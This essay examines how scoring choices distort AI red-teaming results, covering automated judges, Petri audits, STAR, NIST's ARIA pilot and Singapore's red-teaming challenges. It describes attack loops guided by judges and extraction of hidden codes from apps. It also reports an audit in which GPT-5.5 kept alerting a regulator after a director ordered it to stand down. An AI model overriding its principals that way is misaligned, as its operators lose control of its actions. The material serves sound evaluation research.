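Changing the scorer can also reverse a comparison between models. In the experiment with eight automated scorers described at the start, Wan and colleagues' human labels showed little difference between the models, with attacks succeeding on 4.2% of requests for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, making Llama 3 look safer, while OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% and 7.7%, making it look more dangerous. Only the difference under OpenAI Moderation remained statistically significant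 after Wan and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

They traced both results to particular mistakes. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 Llama 3 replies labelled as failures, nearly all of them involving misinformation. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama 3 replies that the human labeller had passed, and 32 of those appeared to be refusals, mostly to requests about bombs or other weapons.

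Wan and colleagues scored finished replies, so these mistakes affected only the totals. In a loop where the judge's scores guide the attacker, they would affect the attacks too. With OpenAI Moderation as the judge, the attacker might stop after a refusal that mentions a bomb. With the HarmBench classifier, it might keep trying after it had already gotten a convincing piece of fake news.

### Petri and the auditor's own conduct

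Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, separates probing from scoring. An auditor receives a short "seed instruction" describing what to test. It then invents a situation and simulates everything in it, including the user and the results of any software the target model tries to operate. A judge reads the finished transcript, scores the target from 1 to 10 on a long list of behaviours, and gives an overall score for how concerning its conduct was.

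The judge's verdict comes too late to influence that conversation, which removes one of the problems with the loop. The auditor still has to interpret the target's replies to choose its next move, and it can normally rewind the conversation and try a different approach. The tool also allows the same model to be both auditor and judge.

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing suspicious examples from a training dataset would make GPT-4.1 behave better after training on it. They used GPT-5.5 to both attack and judge the models, running 1,500 audits on the original model and on each of four retrained versions. The average concern score was 2.82 for the original, 2.95 after training on the full dataset, and 2.91 after training on the dataset filtered by their method.

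If GPT-5.5 scores harshly in general, that should largely cancel out when versions are compared. It could still have treated one version differently, and Chen and colleagues report no scores from another judge that might reveal this. But a second judge wouldn't have made the result conclusive, because the differences from the original model were all within the margin of error once the researchers allowed for similar audits tending to get similar scores.

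Conversation length also seemed to matter. In audits of up to 30 turns, the filtered version scored 0.09 points above the original and the unfiltered version 0.13. In audits of up to 10 turns, the increases were 0.31 and 0.26, so the filtered version looked slightly worse. This change in ranking isn't reliable because the shorter audits covered the versions unevenly, but it shows why readers would want to know how the auditor behaved, including whether it pressed each version equally hard.

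Ahlqvist and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol separately score how faithfully the auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had carried out its seed instruction. The judges had to ignore whether the target had misbehaved. If the test was about what an agent would do unprompted, they had to mark the auditor down for hinting at the behaviour it was looking for. Rating the auditor can reveal this kind of steering, at least when the hint is visible in the transcript, whereas re-scoring the target can't.

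These ratings helped interpret an ambiguous result. To make the conversations more realistic, Ahlqvist and colleagues had a second copy of the target suggest improvements to each of the auditor's messages and choose among the revised versions. Concern scores then rose for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 but fell for GPT-5.5. The rating of how well the auditor had followed its instructions also fell sharply for GPT-5.5, from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, so its lower concern scores may reflect a different test rather than better behavior in realistic situations.

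The researchers traced the auditor's drift to the suggestions. GPT-5.5's suggestions mentioned the purpose of the test in about 9% of cases, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. On ten of the worst-affected instructions, having Opus 4.8 make the suggestions brought the auditor back to its task, while replacing GPT-5.5 as the target did not. Drift doesn't explain GPT-5.5's lower concern scores. In audits that scored at least 8 out of 10 for following instructions, the concern score fell by 0.42 points, almost the same as the 0.43-point drop across all audits.

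An auditor can also follow its instructions and still give an easier test. In one ordinary audit, GPT-5.5 was monitoring pollution at a power station and found the plant reporting false readings. It alerted the regulator, and did so again after a director ordered it to stand down. In the more realistic version, the plant had not exceeded any limit, its manager was available and nobody told GPT-5.5 to stand down. It raised a single alert through the approved channel. Both audits used the same instruction, but the second never put the model in the situation that had led to its drastic action.

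Ahlqvist and colleagues found the same general change for every target, with less pressure to act and a slower build-up. A rating of the auditor should therefore cover how hard it pushed as well as whether it stayed on the subject.

Nobody compared these ratings of the auditor with human ratings. The researchers did check the judges' ratings of whether the target had voiced suspicion that it was being tested. On 65 transcripts, the average of the two judges' scores correlated at 0.80 with one annotator's ratings. But the annotator could read the judges' scores and reasons while deciding, which may have pulled the annotator's ratings toward theirs. Every transcript had also been flagged by at least one judge, so the check couldn't reveal suspicions that every judge had missed.

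### When a different judge helps

A different judge helps when it doesn't share the first judge's errors. In the check on those 65 transcripts, the average of the two judges' scores was typically off by 1.45 points, compared with 1.60 for Opus 5 alone and 1.52 for GPT-5.6 Sol alone. The gain is small, but averaging also makes the result less dependent on one model's quirks.

Ahlqvist and colleagues also used a different judge to rule out a more serious problem. In their realism experiments, the target had helped to improve the conversations and then judged how realistic they were, so the conversations might have become more realistic only by its standards. They therefore had GPT-5.5 judge some of the conversations prepared for Opus 4.8, and the reverse, so that the judge had taken no part in the search. The improved conversations were still rated more realistic than the ordinary ones, although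 the size of the gain and the ranking of the methods changed.

Using several judges doesn't always work better than using one good judge. When Erez and colleagues combined Grok 4.1 with two other models by majority vote, agreement with the reference was 88.1%, compared with 89.3% for Grok alone, because the two weaker judges could outvote it. In one category, about whether the target would engage with controversial topics, agreement was between 59% and 63% for each of the three judges and for their majority vote.

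Voting fails when judges make the same mistakes, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* provides the clearest evidence that they do. One judge was right about 54% of replies overall, but only 17% of those that the other three had all got wrong. If its errors had been independent of theirs, it would have been right about half the time on those replies. For several kinds of request, the judges were nearly unanimous and usually wrong. Some of these shared errors may come from how the researchers chose the replies, since any that had fooled the first judge were likely to fool similar ones.

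Judges from different companies can also share an error because they have the same instructions. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 5 developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Many of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or let the judge decide what counted as harm. Two unrelated models asked to rate "harm" from 1 to 5, without further explanation, may both give the pizza headline a 4. Of the scorers Wan and colleagues tested, GPT-4o with written criteria and a yes-or-no question agreed most closely with their human labels, with a kappa of 0.81. Their four sets of instructions for GPT-4o differed in several ways, so the criteria may not be the only reason for this result, but rewriting the instructions is at least worth trying before adding another judge.

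Finding errors that the judges share requires a check that doesn't depend on another model's opinion. People need to label some of the replies on which all the judges agreed, including those they all passed, because a sample of disagreements will miss any mistake that every judge made. For some failures, a few lines of code are enough, such as checking whether an agent sent an email to a particular address.

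## Designs that give probing and scoring to different people

Code can check for some failures, but most red teaming depends on somebody's judgement. A project can reduce the prober's influence on that judgement in at least six ways. Having someone else score can help with anchoring, self-confirmation, a stake in the result and divided attention, but only a change to the probing can reduce steering.

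| Design | What it reduces | What it leaves | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prober scores against criteria fixed beforehand | Some self-confirmation and anchoring | Steering, a stake, most divided attention | Writing the criteria |
| The prober scores, and someone else re-scores a random sample | The average effect of all four scoring distortions | Steering, and errors in individual scores | Reading the sample |
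| Someone else scores every transcript blind | All four scoring distortions, as far as they come from the prober | Steering | Reading everything at least once |
| A second assessor watches live | Divided attention, and some of the other scoring distortions | Steering | A second person for the whole session |
| Different people write, deliver and score the probes | The scoring distortions, and steering by whoever delivers the probes | Steering built into the written probes | More staff, less freedom to follow up |
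| Several probers and several scorers work in all combinations, with adjudication | One person's influence on the conversation or the score | Beliefs that everyone shares | Many more conversations and readings |

### How well each design works

Criteria fixed beforehand leave the prober less to interpret, much as a medical checklist does. The medical evidence is mixed. A checklist seemed to keep a student's confident manner from affecting the score, but even with a checklist, the Florida patients disagreed with observers about plain facts. A prober who wants a success can also mark a criterion as met regardless of what the model did. Still, criteria take little effort to add, and every other design needs them too.

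Re-scoring a random sample shows the average bias in the prober's scores, so the project can correct its overall rate, but it doesn't correct individual scores outside the sample. In the depression trials, re-scoring found a gap of about one point at screening and almost none later. Knowing that someone will check may also change how probers behave, as it did with some of the monitored site raters.

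Blind scoring of every transcript keeps the prober's expectation, stake and busyness from influencing the scorer's judgment directly. Its main limit is that the prober can still steer the conversation, which affected even the uninformed listeners in the mock-theft experiment. A blind scorer can also anchor on the first few messages or get tired, but these errors do less harm to a comparison between models, because a scorer who doesn't know which model is which can't easily favour one.

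A live assessor, like the silent one in Cambridge speaking tests, only watches. Having one adds little in a text chat, because a scorer can read the log later. It makes more sense for a voice model, or for an agent that clicks through websites faster than anyone can describe its actions. The assessor will find it hard to stay blind, though. A prober who mutters "got it" reveals their verdict, and two colleagues who spend a day trying to break a model may both start hoping that it breaks.

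One person can write the probes, another deliver them and a third score the responses. This is the only one of these designs that limits steering within a single conversation. The person delivering the probes doesn't know which model the team expects to fail, so they have no reason to push that model harder. Loaded questions remain loaded when someone else delivers them, as in Hill and colleagues' mock interrogations, but at least every model receives the same wording.

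When probes are written in advance, nobody can follow up freely. A writer can prepare branches ("if it refuses, send B"), but the best attacks often depend on a reply that nobody predicted. AI testing allows a less restrictive compromise that wouldn't work with a human suspect. The prober writes freely while the software conceals which model is answering, so the prober can still push hard but can't easily push one model harder because of its reputation.

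In the fully crossed design, every prober tests every model and several people score each transcript. It is the only design in the table that can estimate prober and scorer effects separately. With four probers, two models and 25 conversations per pairing, a project has 200 conversations, and two scorers per conversation make 400 readings before an adjudicator looks at the disagreements. *CART*, which uses seven probers and seven scorers, shows that the design is practical with automated testers. Averaging across probers won't remove a bias they all share, such as a belief that model A is the unsafe one. An adjudicator who sees only disagreements will also miss any mistake that both scorers made.

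### Correcting a rate from a double-scored sample

Suppose a prober reports failures in 39% of 1,000 conversations, and a second scorer blindly re-scores a random 200 of them. The counts below are invented to match the earlier worked example.

| | Second scorer: failure | Second scorer: no failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prober: failure | 57 | 21 | 78 |
| Prober: no failure | 3 | 119 | 122 |
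| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

If the second scorer is right, the prober's sensitivity (Se) is 57/60 = 0.95 and the false-positive rate (f) is 21/140 = 0.15. The earlier formula gave the reported rate, R, as p·Se + (1 − p)·f. Solving it for p, the true share of failures, gives:

p = (R − f) / (Se − f) = (0.39 − 0.15) / (0.95 − 0.15) = 0.30

So this prober elicited real failures in about 30% of these conversations, whereas a neutral prober would have found them in 20%.

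The correction assumes that the second scorer is correct. If that person is the neutral scorer from the earlier example, the corrected figure will be 30.5%, which is what that scorer would have reported after reading every conversation. The sample must include conversations that the prober passed, because the project can't estimate Se or f without them. The correction also assumes that the error rates are the same in the sample as in the conversations to which the project applies them.

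That last assumption fails most easily when a project compares models. Suppose the prober wrongly flags 15% of harmless conversations with model A but 25% with model B, because they expect B to fail. If B really fails 20% of the time, the prober will report 39%, and correcting that with A's error rates gives 30%. The project should therefore estimate the error rates separately for each model. If the prober had reported 12% for a third model, the formula would give an impossible rate of about −4%, which means that the false-positive rate for that model was probably below 15%, or that chance has distorted one of the figures.

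The formula also gains little precision from the 800 conversations that only the prober scored. In this example, the corrected rate has a standard error of about 2.9 points, compared with 3.2 points from using the second scorer's verdicts on the other 200 alone. For a random sample, a better method is to calculate how often the second scorer upheld each kind of verdict. They confirmed 57 of the 78 failures (73%) and overturned 3 of the 122 passes (2.5%). Applying those shares to all 390 reported failures and 610 reported passes gives 285 + 15 = 300 real failures, again 30%, with a standard error of about 2.4 points. The formula with Se and f is still useful when the error rates come from elsewhere, such as scripted conversations in which the number of failures is known.

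### STAR

STAR, the Google DeepMind framework introduced at the start, combines several of these designs. First, its software controls how people probe by giving each red teamer an instruction with up to five parts: the rule to break, how adversarial to be (low, medium or high), the kind of use to imitate, a topic that the red teamer picks before starting, and, for hate speech and stereotypes, the demographic group to target. Setting the level of pressure in advance doesn't remove steering, but a project could then compare two models at the same level.

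The red teamer decides when to stop and records a first verdict. The two annotators then rate the conversation and explain their ratings. Medical questions go to people with medical training, questions about public affairs go to fact-checkers, and attacks on a demographic group go mainly to members of that group. When a case goes to arbitration, the arbitrator reads the conversation and both explanations, and the project keeps all three ratings.

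Matching the annotators to the targeted group seems to have changed the scores. Weidinger and colleagues report that members of the targeted group judged the rule broken in 45% of cases, compared with 39% for outsiders. (Their text gives 30% for outsiders, but their tables give 38% or 39%.) The gap was wider for hate speech (50% and 41%) than for stereotypes (44% and 41%), where it could easily be chance. Outsiders rated only 38% of these conversations, so part of the gap could come from which conversations they received.

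Whether probers belonged to the targeted group made no clear difference to their success. Members of the group conducted about half of the attacks on it and got the model to break the assigned rule 26% of the time, against 29% for outsiders (p = 0.30). This is evidence for separating the roles. If knowledge of a prejudice matters more for recognizing a failure than for producing one, a project can choose scorers who have that knowledge and let anyone probe.

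Despite this care, agreement was only moderate. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic much like kappa, was 0.50 on the four-point scale and 0.47 when the ratings were reduced to broken or not broken. Annotators disagreed about whether a story containing stereotypes promoted them or only described them. Some excused the model when the attacker had tricked it, although they had been instructed to consider only what the model had done. These annotators were trying to allow for steering, but the form had no place for that, so it affected only some people's scores.

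Weidinger and colleagues praise the arbitrators' reasoning, which usually weighed both sides, but they had no correct answers to check the verdicts against. They also don't compare the red teamers' first verdicts with the annotators' ratings. STAR collected both for thousands of conversations, so comparing them would be one of the largest available tests of whether probers overrate their own attacks.

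### NIST's ARIA pilot

In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) write that one criticism of in-house red teaming is that it is "not sufficiently blinded". They helped to organize public red teaming in autumn 2024 for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It enrolled 457 US residents. The top 30 scorers formed the pool for a later in-person event, so participants stood to gain from success.

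*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a NIST test of seven applications submitted by five organizations. Red teamers tried to make the applications reveal television spoilers, suggest meals that broke a user's dietary rules, or give false travel information. The spoilers stood in for confidential information.

Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024), in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*, set out the procedure:

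1. Red teamers use a common interface that hides which application they are testing.
2. After each session they fill in a questionnaire about their strategy and results. The project keeps their answers away from the annotators.
3. Annotators train on example dialogues and have to pass a test. They receive reference material, such as the plot of the series in question, but nobody tells them whether a dialogue came from red teaming, ordinary use or an automated script.
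4. They judge whether the application released something it should have withheld, or withheld something it should have given. If it did, they also record whether the user's actions caused this.
5. They discuss hard cases and try to reach consensus. If they can't, the project records the separate judgements and takes no majority vote.
6. Senior annotators check a sample.

The question about the user's actions is a good solution to the problem STAR's annotators had, because it lets a scorer record that the model failed and, separately, that the prober pushed it into failing. The blinding is weaker than it sounds, since an attack is often easy to recognize from the dialogue, as Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge. They also forbid annotators to infer intentions from what an application writes. That rule works well for spoilers, but it would rule out scoring a test of whether a model is hiding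 a goal.

In NIST (2025), four annotators made 964 risk judgements across 508 dialogues before calibration (the discussion of hard cases). They found a violation in 185, found none in 445 and couldn't tell in 111. The question didn't arise in the other 223. After calibration, they counted 49 violations and 218 non-violations, so the share of definite answers that were violations fell from 29% to 18%. The two tallies cover different numbers of judgements, so part of the fall may come from which dialogues the second tally includes. Still, the fall suggests that outside scorers who haven't yet agreed on a standard can shift a rate about as much as a biased prober can.

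ARIA keeps the red teamers' opinions away from the annotators but then puts them back into the final score. NIST's example results for three applications, on a scale where 10 is the worst, show how:

| | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| From annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| From red teamers | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| Red-teaming score | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |

The red-teaming score is the simple average of the two rows above it. Half of the red teamers' part comes from their own reports of how many attacks succeeded, so their self-scoring makes up a quarter of the total. The red teamers' part lowered the score in all three cases, but that doesn't show they were lenient, because the two groups answered different questions. A red teamer might count two successes in ten attacks, while an annotator would mark the whole dialogue as a violation. NIST publishes the parts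 separately, so a reader who distrusts self-scores can leave them out. In September 2026, NIST followed the pilot with a manual for planning such evaluations.

### Singapore's red teaming challenge

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, wrote that other people must verify a red teamer's judgement that an output is harmful (IMDA, 2025). Its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes how it did this when testing four language models for cultural bias.

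Fifty-four specialists from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, first helped to define which biases mattered in each country. They then competed to draw those biases out of models that they knew only by codenames such as "Kai" and "Nebula Whisper", and submitted the replies they considered biased with a reason for each. Trained annotators, rather than the specialists, decided whether to accept each submission. The specialists had a stake in those decisions because a success earned three points if it took one prompt and one point if it took three, with bonuses for variety.

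| | Submitted | Accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person, English | 829 | 408 | 49% |
| In person, regional languages | 1,380 | 927 | 67% |
| Online, all languages | 3,104 | 1,887 | 61% |

Annotators thus rejected about four in ten claims, similar to the half that failed the check in *Adversarial NLI*. Without the annotators' check, those claims would have inflated the results considerably. But the rejection rate is an imperfect measure of bias among the probers. The scoring guide was meant to "incentivize, not penalize", so competitors had little reason to hold back doubtful replies.

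IMDA calls these shares success rates, and takes the higher figure for regional languages as a sign that the models' safeguards are weaker outside English. But the shares measure how often annotators accepted a competitor's claim. They can't show how often a model failed, because nobody scored the replies that competitors didn't submit. The scorers also differed by language, with IMDA's staff scoring the English submissions and each country's appointed annotator scoring the regional ones. The 18-point gap could come from the models, from more lenient annotators or from competitors who were better judges of bias in their own language. IMDA warns that its results are only indicative, and reports that acceptance varied a lot between countries.

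The annotators weren't really blind to the prober's verdict either, because they knew that somebody had flagged every reply they read. Mixing in unflagged replies would have fixed this and shown how much bias the competitors had missed.

Competitors still steered the model even though other people did the scoring. IMDA told competitors to write as ordinary users would, and told annotators to reward only natural interactions. Yet in one of IMDA's examples of a successful prompt, the competitor begs the model to say whether people from Seoul, Jeolla or Gyeongsang are prettiest, and forbids any explanation. The model chose Seoul. IMDA later noted that a model forced to choose may take the first option, and suggested reversing the order to check. It also recommended that future guides for annotators cover leading prompts.

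The 2026 challenge avoided most of these disputes by testing something else. More than 80 participants tried to extract hidden codes from simulated apps. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) counted an attack as successful if it produced a valid code. Anyone can check whether a code is valid, so it hardly matters who scores the attack. The results still depend heavily on the prober's effort. One participant needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to break an app in English, but only one simple question in Khmer. The apps also sometimes leaked data in response to a prompt they had previously resisted, so a prober who stopped after one refusal would have reported the app as safer than it was.

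### What to show the scorer, and when

A scorer needs the whole conversation, the written criteria, and any facts the criteria depend on. To keep the scoring blind, the project has to hide the prober's prediction and verdict, including whether the prober flagged the conversation, and remove any lines where the model names itself.

It is harder to decide whether the scorer should know the prober's intent. Suppose a prober asks which cleaning products are dangerous to combine. The reply could be ordinary safety advice or a disguised recipe for a dangerous mixture. A scorer who doesn't know what the prober wanted may miss the recipe, but one who does know may see a recipe that isn't there.

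Staged disclosure deals with this by collecting two scores. Before the conversation, the prober writes a short statement of what they want to test, without predicting the result. The scorer reads the transcript and records a score, then reads the statement and may add a revised score, keeping the original. If the scores barely change, the missing context didn't matter much. If they rise, the statement may have helped the scorer recognize a real problem, or it may have led them to see one that wasn't there. Researchers could tell these apart by attaching similar statements to conversations known to be harmless and checking whether those scores rise too.

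The revised score may stay too close to the first one, because people stick to their own earlier decisions, as the Swedish police officers seem to have done. Giving a few randomly chosen scorers the statement from the start would show how large this effect is. Arbitrators could also work in stages. In STAR, they read both annotators' arguments before giving a rating. If they also gave an independent rating before reading the arguments, comparing the two ratings would show how much the arguments influenced them.

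### Keeping the final judge out of the search

Automated attacks need a judge to guide them, but that judge shouldn't also supply the published score, because the search keeps attempts that the judge wrongly marks as successes. In the earlier example with ten attempts per goal, a 5% error rate produced about 40 false successes per 100 goals.

Suppose a second judge, which took no part in the search, scores those 40 replies. If it also makes mistakes 5% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first judge's, it will accept only two. If it repeats half of the first judge's mistakes, it will accept 20. So the final judge has to differ from the first in something like its criteria or training. A fresh call to the same model may achieve very little. A project can still read the scores, rewrite its attacks and run them again, even if its judge, like Petri's, scores only finished transcripts.

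Once a team tunes its attacks to the final judge's verdicts, that judge is also guiding the search, though more slowly. The team then needs a new final judge or a fresh set of human labels. It should also send the final judge a random sample of the replies that the guiding judge did not count as failures, in case some of them were.

### Cost, context and shared assumptions

IMDA found annotation the hardest part of its challenge. It needed annotators who knew each language and culture, and some struggled to finish in time. At a larger scale, people cannot read everything. Gray Swan (2025) reports that participants in a contest the company ran with the UK AI Security Institute made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 anonymous models and achieved 62,000 recorded breaks.

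Reading everything may be too expensive, but reading a sample shouldn't be. If the scoring in a contest of that size wrongly accepted just 1% of failed attempts, more than 17,000 of the 62,000 breaks, or about 28%, would be false. A random sample of 200 breaks would be enough to reveal a problem that large.

A stronger objection is that outside scorers lack the prober's context, but much of what a prober knows doesn't come from the conversation. STAR chose scorers who already had the relevant background, and the statement of intent supplies most of the rest. Some judgements may still depend on having taken part, as in the Turing tests. In those cases, a project could publish both the prober's and the outsider's scores and explain the difference, which averaging would hide.

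The hardest objection to answer is that outside scorers may share the prober's assumptions. The team running the probing often recruits and trains the scorers and writes their instructions. In Singapore, the red teamers helped define the biases that annotators later looked for. This added local knowledge that IMDA's staff may have lacked, but it also let the probers influence the scoring before it began. Training and calibration can make the problem harder to see, because scorers trained to agree will also agree on the team's mistakes.

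Scorers from another organization can help, especially if they write their own criteria, and so can a few conversations with known answers. But some disagreements don't have a known answer. In one Singapore submission, a man from the Indian state of Bihar wanted help finding a partner, the model suggested cities in Bihar, and the red teamer flagged this as a lack of regional inclusivity. IMDA thought the reply might just be sensible advice, since many people look for a partner from their own region. More scorers would only show how people are split on such a reply. The project has to choose a rule before the test and publish it. If the choice changes which model looks safer, the project should report the results under both rules.
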